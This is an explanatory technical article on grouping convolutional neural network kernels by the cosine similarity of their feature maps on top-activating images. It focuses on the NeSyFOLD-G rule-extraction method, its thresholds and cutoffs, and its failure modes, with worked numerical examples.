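# Grouping Convolutional Kernels by Their Responses to Their Most-Activating Images

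## Kernels, feature maps and top images

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, most of which apply small learned filters. Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, what those filters respond to and how the network uses the responses. The last convolutional layer alone often has hundreds of filters, which is too many to study one at a time, and many of them respond to much the same thing. Kernel grouping treats similar filters as one unit, so there are fewer units to study.

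### From an image to a number

A kernel, also called a filter or a channel in papers, is a small block of weights. The network slides it across the input, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position, and adds up the products. These sums form a grid called a feature map, whose values are high where the kernel's pattern is present. The first layer's input is the image, while the last convolutional layer's input is the output of the layer before it, so a kernel there can respond to something as complicated as a wheel or a dog's muzzle.

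Most CNNs then apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(x) = max(0, x), to each entry of the feature map. This replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

VGG-16, a widely studied CNN, has 512 kernels in its last convolutional layer, each with a map of 14 by 14 values, so a single image produces about 100,000 numbers in that layer. Ranking images by how strongly they activate a kernel requires reducing each map to a single number. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023), which presents the rule-extraction method NeSyFOLD-G, takes the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) averages the values when testing whether an image contains a concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*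 (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the maximum when testing a single kernel as an airplane detector.

Ranking images by the norm, maximum or mean of their feature maps can give different orders. For example, the maps (0, 0, 0, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a norm of 4, but the first has the higher maximum and the second has the higher mean. Ranking by the maximum therefore favours images with one small, strong match, while ranking by the mean favours images in which a weaker match fills the frame.

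### Top images

A kernel's top images are the images, or patches of images, that activate it most strongly. To find them, one runs a dataset through the network, records the kernel's activation for each image, and keeps the few images with the highest activations. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes an early version that sorts about 10 million candidate regions by a unit's activation and drops overlapping ones before displaying the best. Much of a whole photograph is irrelevant to the kernel, so some methods also locate the part that matters. The procedure in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) covers up 11-by-11-pixel squares of each top image and records how much the activation changes.

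Researchers interpret kernels through their top images because a person can learn almost nothing from looking at weights that act on other feature maps instead of pixels. This method also needs no labels or predefined list of concepts. The main alternative is to synthesise an image that maximises the activation. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, prefer real images because synthetic ones often look like nothing in the training data. They keep 30 images per neuron, while Padalkar and Gupta keep ten. Using top images assumes that the strongest responses are typical, but Fong and Vedaldi warn that extreme responses can favour cases that happen to be easy to interpret.

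### Similarity and clusters

To group kernels one needs a measure of how alike two of them are. The commonest is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Writing a feature map's values in a row turns it into a vector. The map (0, 0, 0, 4) has cosine similarity 1 with (0, 0, 0, 1), 0.5 with (2, 2, 2, 2), and 0 with (4, 0, 0, 0). The measure therefore depends on where two kernels respond and ignores the overall strength of their responses. It lies between 0 and 1 when no entry is negative, as after ReLU. Dreyer and colleagues apply the same formula to vectors from a separate image-and-text model, which can have negative entries, so the range there is −1 to 1.

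Forming groups from similarities requires a rule. The simplest rule groups a kernel with every other kernel whose similarity to it exceeds a fixed threshold. Agglomerative clustering starts with each kernel in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are close enough. In single linkage, the closeness of two clusters is the similarity of their most similar pair of members; in complete linkage, it is the similarity of their least similar pair. K-means fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance. It assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats until nothing changes.

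These rules can group the same three kernels differently. Suppose A and B have similarity 0.85, B and C also 0.85, A and C only 0.6, and the threshold is 0.8. Single linkage puts all three together because B is similar enough to both A and C. Complete linkage joins one pair and leaves the third kernel out. A threshold around each kernel gives overlapping groups, where B's group contains all three kernels and A's contains only A and B.

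*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) made early use of clustering in CNNVis, a visual tool that displays a network as clusters of neurons. The paper uses "neuron" for a kernel in a convolutional layer. For each neuron, CNNVis computes the average activation on every class in the training set, which gives a vector of ten numbers if there are ten classes. It then clusters these vectors with k-means or a similar algorithm. The tool uses top images only after clustering, when it shows each neuron through its five most-activating patches. Two neurons that respond to different parts of a truck could therefore land in the same cluster just because both are active on trucks.

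Liu and colleagues call a cluster "pure" when the top patches of its neurons come from one class. In a network with a quarter of the usual width, an expert found a last-layer cluster with three truck neurons and one automobile neuron, which turned out to respond about equally to both classes. In a network four times wider than usual, the same expert found several neurons in the lower layers with almost the same features. With the extra width, error on the test images rose from 11.33% to 12.33%. These observations about the neurons are one user's reading of a display, and three of the six experts who helped design it also co-wrote the paper. Users could also drag a neuron from one cluster to another, which the experts wanted because they did not expect the clustering to be right every time.

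### Many kernels for one concept, many concepts for one kernel

Later studies gave better counts of overlapping kernels. Bau and colleagues compared the 512 kernels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer with 1,825 visual concepts and found matches for 93 of the concepts, with several kernels each for concepts such as "airplane" and "head". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports up to 37 airplane units in a ResNet, another common type of CNN. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred dog-related neurons in one ResNet. But "dog" is a broad label, and they also found kernels for specific textures of dog fur in this network, so the neurons are hardly copies of one another.

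Grouping is difficult because kernels that share a label may be duplicates, or each may carry a part of the concept that the others lack. Fong and Vedaldi give evidence for the second possibility. They trained a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer to recognise each concept and compared it with the best single filter. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older CNN, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts at detecting the concept, and for 75.7% at outlining it. For most kinds of concept, detection accuracy levelled off only at about 50 filters, whereas duplicates would have added little after the first. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) raises the same question about four filters that all respond to buttons or keys. Merging them would simplify the reader's job, but they might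 be jointly encoding the concept or helping the network to tell similar classes apart.

The opposite problem is the polysemantic kernel, which responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) examined the top 100 images for neurons near the end of Inception V3, another image classifier. Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and most of the neurons analysed were polysemantic to some degree. The number of concepts found for a neuron depends partly on the distance threshold used to cluster its top images. For neuron 1, a low threshold gave separate clusters for scuba divers and for other underwater scenes, and a higher one gave a single cluster.

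A kernel can respond to several classes without being polysemantic. One AlexNet filter in Fong and Vedaldi's study responds to sheep, horses and cows, but it appears to detect the torso of a grazing animal, which is arguably one concept. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a test to distinguish the two cases. For each of two classes, they compute how much every channel in the preceding layer contributes to the channel under study, and they call that channel polysemantic if the two lists of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5. Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, scores 0.47, just under a cut-off they chose themselves. They found stronger evidence that the two responses have different sources when they split every such channel in the layer in two by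 deleting the connections that served one class or the other. Each half averaged more than 100% of the original activation on images of its own class, and was close to inactive or slightly negative on images of the other.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that superposition explains why one channel may respond to both clocks and cauliflowers. A network may have more concepts to encode than it has channels, and sharing a channel does little harm when two concepts rarely occur in the same image. Consistent with this, Dreyer and colleagues found more polysemantic neurons in the narrow ResNet18 and more redundant ones in the larger ResNet101. Some kernels fit neither description. For example, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) shows a neuron whose top patches have no consistent pattern.

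*NeurFlow* (2025) starts from redundancy and polysemanticity, which any grouping method has to deal with. Redundancy is the reason to group kernels, but polysemanticity makes grouping hard to do well. For example, a rule that puts each kernel in exactly one group must place channel 1660, which responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, with only one of them.

### Four yardsticks

Whether a grouping has made a network easier to understand depends on the measure. The easiest thing to measure is the size of the explanation. Padalkar and Gupta extract a rule-set, a list of if-then rules that reproduces the network's classifications, and count its conditions. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) gives some evidence that size matters to readers. In its experiments, almost every increase in complexity slowed people down, and extra lines and newly defined concepts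 slowed them much more than repeated terms did. But the count doesn't measure meaning, so a short rule-set full of unintelligible terms scores very well.

A second measure is how well a kernel's active region matches image regions that people, or a model trained on people's labels, have marked as showing a concept. Bau and colleagues take the region where a kernel's activation is in its top 1% and compute intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the kernel's region and the labelled region, divided by the total area they cover. Scores are low even for good detectors. VGG-16's unit 150 has an IoU of only 9.0% with airplanes, yet a simple threshold on its maximum activation separates airplane images from others with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. Scores also depend on which concepts are labelled. *Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges that a unit that matches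 an understandable concept will score badly if the dataset has no label for it.

Coherence here means that the images that activate a group share a single theme, and one can test it by asking people directly. O'Mahony and colleagues showed participants sets of images with one intruder, and the participants found it every time, though the study had only eight participants, three of them experts, and four questions. Dreyer and colleagues recruited over 218 people online and found that scores computed from image similarity correlated with human judgements at above 0.74, so the computed scores are a usable, if imperfect, substitute when a study with people is too expensive.

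The fourth yardstick is the effect of removing units. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Removing the four units most important for "ski resort" cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, just above chance. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed. This is the only one of the four yardsticks that tests whether the network relies on the kernels.

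A grouping can do well on one of these and badly on another. Putting all 512 kernels into one group would give a very short explanation but no coherence. The four ski-resort units would do well as a group on the removal test, but they detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and nobody shown their top images together would see one concept. A group can also be coherent but do badly on the removal test. In a network that diagnoses skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues labelled 40 of 512 neurons as responding to irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and removed them. Adding a red tint to the images still lowered accuracy on the harmless cases by over 20%. The labels may have been accurate, but other neurons presumably carried the same information.

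Coherence can even count against a grouping. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes, which look much alike on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. A person would group the kernel for zebra stripes with the kernel for boarfish stripes, which would hide a difference the network may need to tell the animals apart.

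## How NeSyFOLD-G groups kernels

Padalkar and Gupta designed NeSyFOLD-G to explain an image classifier with a short list of if-then rules. Each condition in a rule tests whether a group of kernels in the last convolutional layer is active on the image. Before learning the rules, the method must form the groups and decide when each counts as active. Its predecessor, *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023), tests each kernel separately.

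### Building the groups

NeSyFOLD-G starts from a trained CNN. Padalkar and Gupta used VGG-16 and resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. They ran the whole training set through the network and took the norm of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. Let $A_{i,k}$ be the feature map that kernel $k$ produces on image $i$, and let $a_{i,k}$ be its norm.

The ten images with the highest norms are kernel $k$'s top images, $i_1,\dots,i_{10}$. On each of them, Padalkar and Gupta compute the cosine similarity between $k$'s map and the map of another kernel, $k'$, and then average the ten scores:

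$$\mathrm{sim}(k,k')=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{g=1}^{10}\cos\left(A_{i_g,k},\,A_{i_g,k'}\right)$$

Kernel $k$'s group contains every kernel whose average similarity exceeds a threshold the user chooses. The rule-sets printed in the paper use 0.8. A kernel always belongs to its own group, because a map's similarity to itself is 1. Repeating the procedure for all 512 kernels takes about 2.6 million comparisons of 196 numbers each, which is far less computation than training the network.

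For example, suppose the maps are 2 by 2, each kernel has two top images instead of ten, and kernels A, B and C have the same two.

| Kernel | Map on image 1 | Norm | Map on image 2 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 5 | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| B | (6, 8, 0, 0) | 10 | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| C | (0, 4, 3, 0) | 5 | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 5 |

On image 1, the dot product of A and B is 18 + 32 = 50. The product of their norms is also 50, so their similarity is 1, although B responds twice as strongly. The dot product of A and C is 16 and the product of their norms is 25, so their similarity is 0.64. All three maps are identical on image 2, so every similarity there is 1. The average similarity is therefore 1 for A and B, and (0.64 + 1)/2 = 0.82 for A and C. A's group contains A, B and C at a threshold of 0.8, but only A and B at a threshold of 0.9.

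On image 1 alone, C would have failed the lower threshold too. Only the average has to pass, so a good match on one image can make up for a poor match on another. With ten images, a kernel could match A perfectly on nine and not at all on the tenth, and still score 0.9.

### From a group to a 0 or a 1

FOLD-SE-M, the algorithm that learns the rules, works here from a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each training image and a column for each group. To fill in the table, Padalkar and Gupta first compute a group norm for each image, which is the mean of the norms of the kernels in the group:

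$$a_{i,G}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}a_{i,k}$$

They then set a cutoff for each group from the mean $\bar a_G$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_G$ of its norms over the whole training set:

$$\theta_G=\alpha\,\bar a_G+\gamma\,\sigma_G,\qquad \alpha=0.6,\ \gamma=0.7$$

The table entry is 1 if the group norm is above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. New images go through the same steps, with the cutoffs from training.

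In the example, the group of A and B has a norm of 7.5 on image 1 and 5 on image 2. If the training set has two more images, with group norms of 1.5 and 0, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.94. The cutoff is then 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 2.94 = 4.16, so the group's column is 1, 1, 0, 0.

The cutoff can be above or below the mean. If a group's norm averages 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the cutoff is 3.35, so the group is active on practically every image and its column is useless for telling classes apart. The cutoff is above the mean only when the standard deviation is more than four sevenths of the mean, which is typical of a group that responds strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest.

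An older rule-extraction system, ERIC, inspired this step. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, in *ERIC* (2020), set each kernel's cutoff at its mean. They also used a different norm, the sum of the absolute values in the map, because it gave higher fidelity (the share of images on which the rules give the same answer as the network) in preliminary experiments. The choice of norm matters more in NeSyFOLD-G than in ERIC because it also determines the top images used to group kernels. For example, the maps (0, 0, 0, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 2) tie under NeSyFOLD-G's norm, but the second scores twice as high as the first under ERIC's.

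Padalkar and colleagues used the same cutoff formula for single kernels in NeSyFOLD, with the same values of α and γ, so a kernel alone in its group gets exactly the same column in NeSyFOLD-G as in NeSyFOLD. For larger groups, averaging the norms can make the cutoff slightly more lenient, because the standard deviation of an average is never larger than the average of the standard deviations. A group's cutoff is therefore at most the average of its members' cutoffs, and it is lower unless their norms rise and fall exactly together.

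### How one kernel can dominate a group

Cosine similarity ignores how strongly a kernel responds, but the group norm does not. A weak kernel and a strong one can therefore end up in the same group, and the strong one then largely determines when the group is active. Suppose kernels D and E have these norms on a training set of four images:

| Image | D's norm | E's norm | Norm of D's group |
|---|---|---|---|
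| 1 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D's top two images are 1 and 2. If E responds in the same places as D on both, E joins D's group. On its own, D has a cutoff of 2.6 and is active on images 1 and 2. The group has a cutoff of 15.6 and is active only on image 3, where D does not respond. E on its own is also active only on image 3, so the group is active on the same image as E and on none of D's.

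These numbers are extreme, and how often something like this happens in a real network depends on how much its kernels differ in strength. Padalkar and Gupta average the raw norms. One remedy would be to divide each kernel's norms by their mean before averaging. In the example, D's group would then be active on images 1, 2 and 3, which covers the responses of both kernels.

The example also depends on group membership being based on only ten images, while the group is used on many more. The paper's smallest set of scene photographs, with bathrooms and bedrooms, has 8,000 training images, and the largest has 40,000. Two kernels that agree on ten of these images may behave quite differently on the rest, but the group norm averages them on every image.

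### Overlapping and one-sided groups

NeSyFOLD-G forms one group for each kernel, so 512 kernels give 512 groups. Grouping changes the columns that FOLD-SE-M can choose from, but not their number. A reader sees fewer groups only because FOLD-SE-M selects the most useful columns and ignores the rest, as it also does with single kernels in NeSyFOLD.

Many of these columns may be nearly the same. In the first example, B and C also have a similarity of 0.82, so at a threshold of 0.8 all three kernels have the same group, and the table contains three identical columns. Identical columns do no harm because the extra copies give the rule learner no new information. Groups that share most but not all of their members are more awkward, because two of them can appear in the rules as separate conditions. Padalkar and Gupta allow for several groups with the same meaning by adding a number to each label,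 as in "wall1" and "wall3", which both appear in one of their rule-sets. They suspect that these two groups respond to patterns typical of bathroom walls, possibly tiles.

Overlapping groups are useful for polysemantic kernels, because a kernel like channel 1660 can belong to both a clock kernel's group and a cauliflower kernel's group. But the kernel still responds to both objects, so a cauliflower raises the norm of the clock group. The group built for channel 1660 is also likely to be small. If half of its top ten images show clocks and half show cauliflowers, a kernel that responds only to clocks will match it on about five of them and average roughly 0.5.

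The similarity score is also asymmetric. Padalkar and Gupta compute $\mathrm{sim}(k,k')$ only on $k$'s top images and $\mathrm{sim}(k',k)$ only on those of $k'$, so the two can differ. For example, E scores 1 on D's top images, so E is in D's group. E's own top two images are image 3 and either image 1 or image 2. D's map on image 3 is all zeros, so cosine similarity is undefined there because the formula divides by zero. Counting it as 0 would give D an average of only 0.5 on E's top images, which leaves D out of E's group.

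This should happen most when one kernel is more specific than another. The group for a striped-pillow kernel would probably include a general pillow kernel, which also responds to striped pillows. But the general kernel's top ten images may contain no striped pillows, in which case its group would exclude the striped-pillow kernel. Some other methods avoid this asymmetry by comparing two kernels on the top images of both.

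### What the similarity measures

Cosine similarity depends on where in an image two kernels respond. Kernels that detect the same thing will usually score high, because that thing is in one place in the image, but a high score doesn't prove that two kernels detect the same thing.

Averaging over ten images removes many coincidental matches, because two unrelated kernels would have to overlap on most of the images. It does not help when two things regularly appear together. Kitchen photographs show cabinets against walls, and road photographs usually show the road surface and its markings in the same part of the image. Kernels for two such things could easily pass the threshold as a pair.

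Padalkar and Gupta describe a group that may be an example of this. Their labelling procedure compares the group's active regions with hand-drawn outlines of objects, and it gave one condition in a kitchen rule the label "cabinet4_wall5". They write that the group may detect cabinets and walls separately, or a region that contains part of each, and that it is hard to tell which. The similarity score cannot distinguish these two cases, because the group's maps could overlap well in both.

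Accidental overlap is probably a bigger problem on two of the paper's other datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of traffic signs. In both, the object sits near the middle of the frame and takes up much of it, so kernels for different strokes or symbols have less room to respond in different places.

The measure can also separate kernels that a person would put together. Suppose one kernel responds to the headboard of a bed and another to its foot. On a photograph of a bed, their maps might be (9, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 9), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Even if the two kernels always responded together, they would score 0 on every such photograph, so NeSyFOLD-G would tend to keep them apart. A method that compared only the norms of their maps across images would group them, and CNNVis could too, as it could group the parts of a truck.

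Other researchers have deliberately used location as a grouping criterion. *Learning Deep Bilinear Transformation for Fine-grained Image Representation* (2019) describes an added network layer whose training encourages channels to overlap in space within a group but not across groups. The reasoning is that different parts of an object lie in different regions of the image, so spatial overlap can identify the parts. This suits that method because its groups should represent separate parts. In a rule about bedrooms, however, one condition for "bed" would be easier to read than two for its ends.

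The score is coarse even as a measure of location. Neighbouring positions in VGG-16's 14-by-14 map are 16 pixels apart in the image, and a response one position away counts as no overlap. Two wheel kernels, one strongest at the hub and the other at the rim, could score badly for this reason alone. Each value in the map also depends on a patch of 196 by 196 pixels, most of a 224-by-224 image, so two kernels that respond at the same position may be responding to different things within that patch.

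The score also depends on how much of each map is active. The maps (5, 4, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 4, 5) have a similarity of 0.98, although each is highest where the other is lowest. Subtracting each map's mean first, as a correlation coefficient does, would give −1. If the 4s were zeros, the cosine similarity would be 0. So two kernels that respond weakly across the whole frame can pass a threshold of 0.8 without having much in common. The score is a much stricter test for kernels with a few active positions.

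Many kernels in the last layers probably fall into the second category. *Network Trimming* (2016) finds 631 neurons in VGG-16 that output zero after ReLU more than 90% of the time. Such neurons are most common in the higher convolutional layers and the fully connected layers. These figures are averages over many images, and a kernel's map will have fewer zeros than usual on its top images. Still, a few positions may determine much of the score.

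### Where the idea came from

Padalkar and Gupta base the grouping on the view that several kernels in the last layer together represent a single concept. They cite *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (Yang, Kim and Joo, 2022) as their motivation. That paper describes a way to explain a kernel's meaning by training a separate model, the explainer, to translate feature maps into words. Yang and colleagues found that giving the explainer only one kernel's map worked very poorly, and they suggest that many kernels capture a visual feature jointly.

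Their solution is to give the explainer all the maps, each multiplied by its cosine similarity to the map of the kernel they want to explain. If $F_u$ is that kernel's map and $F_k$ is any other, the explainer receives

$$F_k^{\mathrm{att}}=\cos(F_u,F_k)\cdot F_k$$

Kernels that respond in the same places as $u$ keep most of their strength, while the others weaken. Yang and colleagues call these weights "spatial correlations", so they too treat the score as a measure of location.

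They compared this weighting with a simpler method that keeps every kernel's values at the positions where $u$ is highly active and sets the rest to zero. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, human raters gave the first word of the explanations a precision of 0.44 with the weighting, 0.34 with the simpler method, and 0.02 with the whole image and no selection. In an earlier layer of a ResNet-50, the precision was 0.26 with the weighting and 0.24 with the simpler method. Most of the improvement therefore comes from selecting the positions where $u$ is highly active, and weighting kernels by similarity adds less.

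NeSyFOLD-G uses the same score for a different purpose. Yang and colleagues compute new weights for every image, and a kernel with a similarity of 0.6 still contributes 60% of its strength. Padalkar and Gupta average the score over ten images and use the average to decide permanently which kernels belong to the group. The experiments with raters support using overlapping kernels to interpret a single kernel, but they didn't test whether all the kernels above a threshold share a meaning.

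The grouping first appeared in July 2023 as an optional step in a workshop paper by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, also titled *NeSyFOLD*. That paper calls the grouped version NeSyFOLD-Group and briefly describes the algorithm, which selects the top ten images for each kernel, finds similar kernels by cosine similarity, and applies a "similarity threshold". The paper gives no formula for combining the norms of a group and leaves the labelling of groups to future work. Padalkar and Gupta supplied both later that year. The two papers report identical results for grouped kernels on every dataset they share, so the algorithm probably had not changed.

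## What the similarity threshold changes

In NeSyFOLD-G, the user sets a single similarity threshold that determines which kernels share a group. Lowering the threshold can only add kernels to a group, so each kernel's group at 0.9 is contained in its group at 0.8. The effect on the rules is harder to predict, because every change in membership also changes the group's norm and its cutoff.

### The two extremes

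Two maps of non-negative numbers score exactly 0 only if they have no active position in common, so at a threshold near 0 almost every pair of kernels passes. If every group contained all 512 kernels, all the groups would have the same norm on any given image, the average over the whole layer, and the same cutoff. FOLD-SE-M would then receive 512 identical columns, each recording only whether the layer as a whole responds strongly to an image. Rules based on these columns could give at most two different answers, so they could not tell ten digits apart. Even with two classes, they would fail unless one class activated the layer more strongly.

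When the threshold is near 1, two kernels share a group only if their maps are almost exact multiples of each other on all ten images. Nearly every kernel is then alone in its group, and the table is essentially the one NeSyFOLD builds from single kernels. The threshold must be below 1, or a kernel would not be in its own group.

Rule-set size is a poor guide to the best threshold between the two extremes, because the shortest rule-sets come from the useless end of the range. Anyone who tunes the threshold for short rules also has to check fidelity, which will drop once the groups ignore distinctions that the network relies on.

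### What a score of 0.8 means

If two kernels are either on or off at each position, and each is on at ten positions, their cosine similarity is the number of positions they share divided by ten. At a similarity of 0.8, they share eight positions and together cover twelve, so their intersection over union is 8/12, or 0.67. *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure* (Egghe and Leydesdorff, 2009) gives the general conversion for vectors of equal norm, which is s/(2 − s) for a cosine similarity of s.

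The threshold also determines whether a kernel for part of an object can be grouped with a kernel for the whole. Suppose the first kernel's map is identical to the second's on one part of the object and zero elsewhere. Their cosine similarity is the norm of the first map divided by the norm of the second. This exceeds 0.8 only if the part accounts for more than 0.8², or 64%, of the second map's sum of squares.

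The kernels for the headboard and the foot of a bed have the maps (9, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 9), so their similarity is 0. A third kernel responds to both ends, and its map, (9, 0, 0, 9), has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. The third kernel's group includes both of the other kernels at a threshold of 0.7 but neither at 0.8. A lower threshold can therefore group the kernels for different parts of an object, provided that some kernel responds to all of those parts.

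### Chains of similar kernels

As the bed example illustrates, cosine similarity is not transitive, so two kernels can both be similar to a third without being similar to each other. This happens because cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and angles can add up. For example, suppose three maps have two positions each, with A = (1, 0), B = (0.87, 0.5) and C = (0.5, 0.87). As vectors, they point at 0°, 30° and 60°. B has a similarity of cos 30° = 0.87 to both A and C, but A and C are 60° apart and have a similarity of only 0.5.

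| Threshold | NeSyFOLD-G | Single linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A}, {B}, {C} |
| 0.8 | {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {B, C} | {A, B, C} | {A, B}, {C} or {A}, {B, C} |
| 0.4 | {A, B, C}, three times | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |

The three rules differ only at the middle threshold. Single linkage goes directly from three separate kernels to one group. Complete linkage has to separate B from one of its two neighbours, and the choice is arbitrary because the two similarities are equal. In a real network the scores would rarely tie, but a difference in the third decimal place could still decide which kernel B joins. NeSyFOLD-G avoids the choice by forming all three overlapping groups, with the drawback that B's group contains both A and C.

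With a fourth kernel, D = (0, 1), at 90°, single linkage at 0.8 puts all four in one group, although A and D share no active position. NeSyFOLD-G never groups A with D at this threshold, because it compares every member of a group directly with the kernel at the group's centre.

How different can two members of the same group be? Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the lowest possible score for the outer pair, in work meant to speed up searches for similar items:

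$$\cos(A,C)\;\ge\;\cos(A,B)\cos(B,C)-\sqrt{\left(1-\cos^2(A,B)\right)\left(1-\cos^2(B,C)\right)}$$

If A and C both score t with B, they score at least 2t² − 1 with each other. At t = 0.8 that minimum is only 0.28. The maps (7, 1) and (1, 7) reach it, since each scores 0.8 with (1, 1) and they score 0.28 with each other. At t = 0.9 the minimum is 0.62. To be sure that any two members of a group score at least 0.8, a user would have to set the threshold at about 0.95.

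Schubert's bound applies to NeSyFOLD-G's averages as well as to single images. If one scales each of a kernel's ten maps to a norm of 1 and joins them into a vector of 1,960 numbers, the cosine similarity of two such vectors is exactly the average of the ten separate scores. But the bound holds only for the ten images that define the group, so A and C could score lower than 0.28 on A's own top images.

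### Similarity by chance

Unrelated maps can also score high. Take two maps with n positions whose values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and suppose that knowing one map's value at a position is no help in guessing the other's. The product of the two values then averages μ², which makes the dot product about nμ². Each squared value averages μ² + σ², so the product of the two norms is about n(μ² + σ²). Dividing one by the other gives the chance level:

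$$c\approx\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

After ReLU, random numbers from a standard normal distribution have a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5. Two unrelated maps of such numbers would therefore score about 0.40²/0.5 = 0.32, or more exactly 1/π. With 196 independent positions, the scores of unrelated pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so practically none would reach 0.8.

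If σ is only half of μ, the chance level is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so about half of all unrelated pairs pass a threshold of 0.8. In a layer of 512 kernels, a typical group would have over 250 members by chance alone.

The chance level depends heavily on how much of a map is active. If a share p of the positions is active and all the active values are equal, the chance level is p. If the values vary, it is lower. *Network Trimming* measured the share of zeros in every layer of VGG-16 on 50,000 photographs and reports 31% in the second convolutional layer and 93% in the last. For maps with an average number of active positions, the chance level could therefore be as high as 0.69 in the early layer but no higher than 0.07 in the late one. The 0.07 limit is too low for NeSyFOLD-G, which compares kernels on top images, where at least one of the two maps has unusually many active positions. But even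 if 40% of the positions were active in both maps, the chance level could not exceed 0.4. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore probably well above chance in VGG-16's last layer, but it might not be in an early layer.

### Subtracting the mean

One can remove the chance level by subtracting each map's mean from its values before computing the cosine similarity. The result is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which averages 0 for unrelated maps. Egghe and Leydesdorff proved that r is exactly 0 when the cosine similarity equals the chance level, if one computes that level from the two maps' own values. When both maps have the same chance level c, their formula for converting a cosine similarity s into a correlation simplifies to

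$$r=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

This is why the maps (5, 4, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 4, 5) have a correlation of −1 even though their cosine similarity is 0.976. Their chance level is 0.988, so they overlap less than two unrelated maps with the same values would. The table below gives the correlation equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.8 for four kinds of map.

| Maps | Chance level | Correlation at a cosine similarity of 0.8 |
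|---|---|---|
| 7% of positions active, all equally | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Standard normal noise after ReLU | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 69% of positions active, all equally | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation half the mean | 0.80 | 0 |

To get a correlation of at least 0.7 everywhere, a researcher would need a cosine threshold of 0.72 for the maps in the first row and 0.91 for those in the third.

Correlation also has a drawback, since it changes with the amount of empty background. The maps (5, 4) and (4, 5) have a correlation of −1. Adding two positions where neither kernel responds gives (5, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 5, 0, 0), and the correlation rises to 0.95. The cosine similarity is 0.98 in both cases. The two measures nearly agree for maps that are mostly zeros, so the choice between them matters less in the last layer than in the early ones.

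Egghe and Leydesdorff faced the same choice in the study of citation patterns. They preferred cosine similarity for drawing networks of similar authors, and used correlation only to set the threshold. To calculate it, they divided each vector's sum by its norm, multiplied the two highest ratios, and divided by the number of entries. No pair of vectors with a cosine similarity above this threshold can have a negative correlation. For 24 information scientists, described by which of 279 papers cited them, the threshold was 0.222. When they described the same 24 people by how often papers cited them together, the equivalent figure was 0.396.

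Applied to feature maps, this rule would give each layer its own minimum threshold. It would exclude every pair that overlaps less than expected by chance, but a pair could pass with only slightly more overlap than that, which does not show that the two kernels detect the same thing. The rule also excludes some pairs with weak positive correlations. Among the information scientists, for example, a threshold of 0.222 removed some links with positive correlations below 0.1. Because the rule uses the layer's two highest ratios, a couple of kernels that respond all over the frame could raise the threshold for all the others and exclude many more weakly correlated pairs.

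### Calibrating against shuffled maps

The formula for the chance level treats all positions alike, but the subject of a photograph is usually near the centre, and so is a handwritten digit. Two kernels that both respond mostly at the centre will overlap more than the formula predicts, even if they detect different things.

A shuffled baseline measures the chance level instead of calculating it from the formula. The simplest version puts the values of one map in random order, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. The maps (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 3, 0) have a similarity of 0.64, and the average over all 24 orderings is 0.49. The formula gives the same chance level, so the shuffle adds only information about how widely chance scores vary. It usually understates that variation because it destroys the smoothness of real maps, in which neighbouring positions tend to have similar values.

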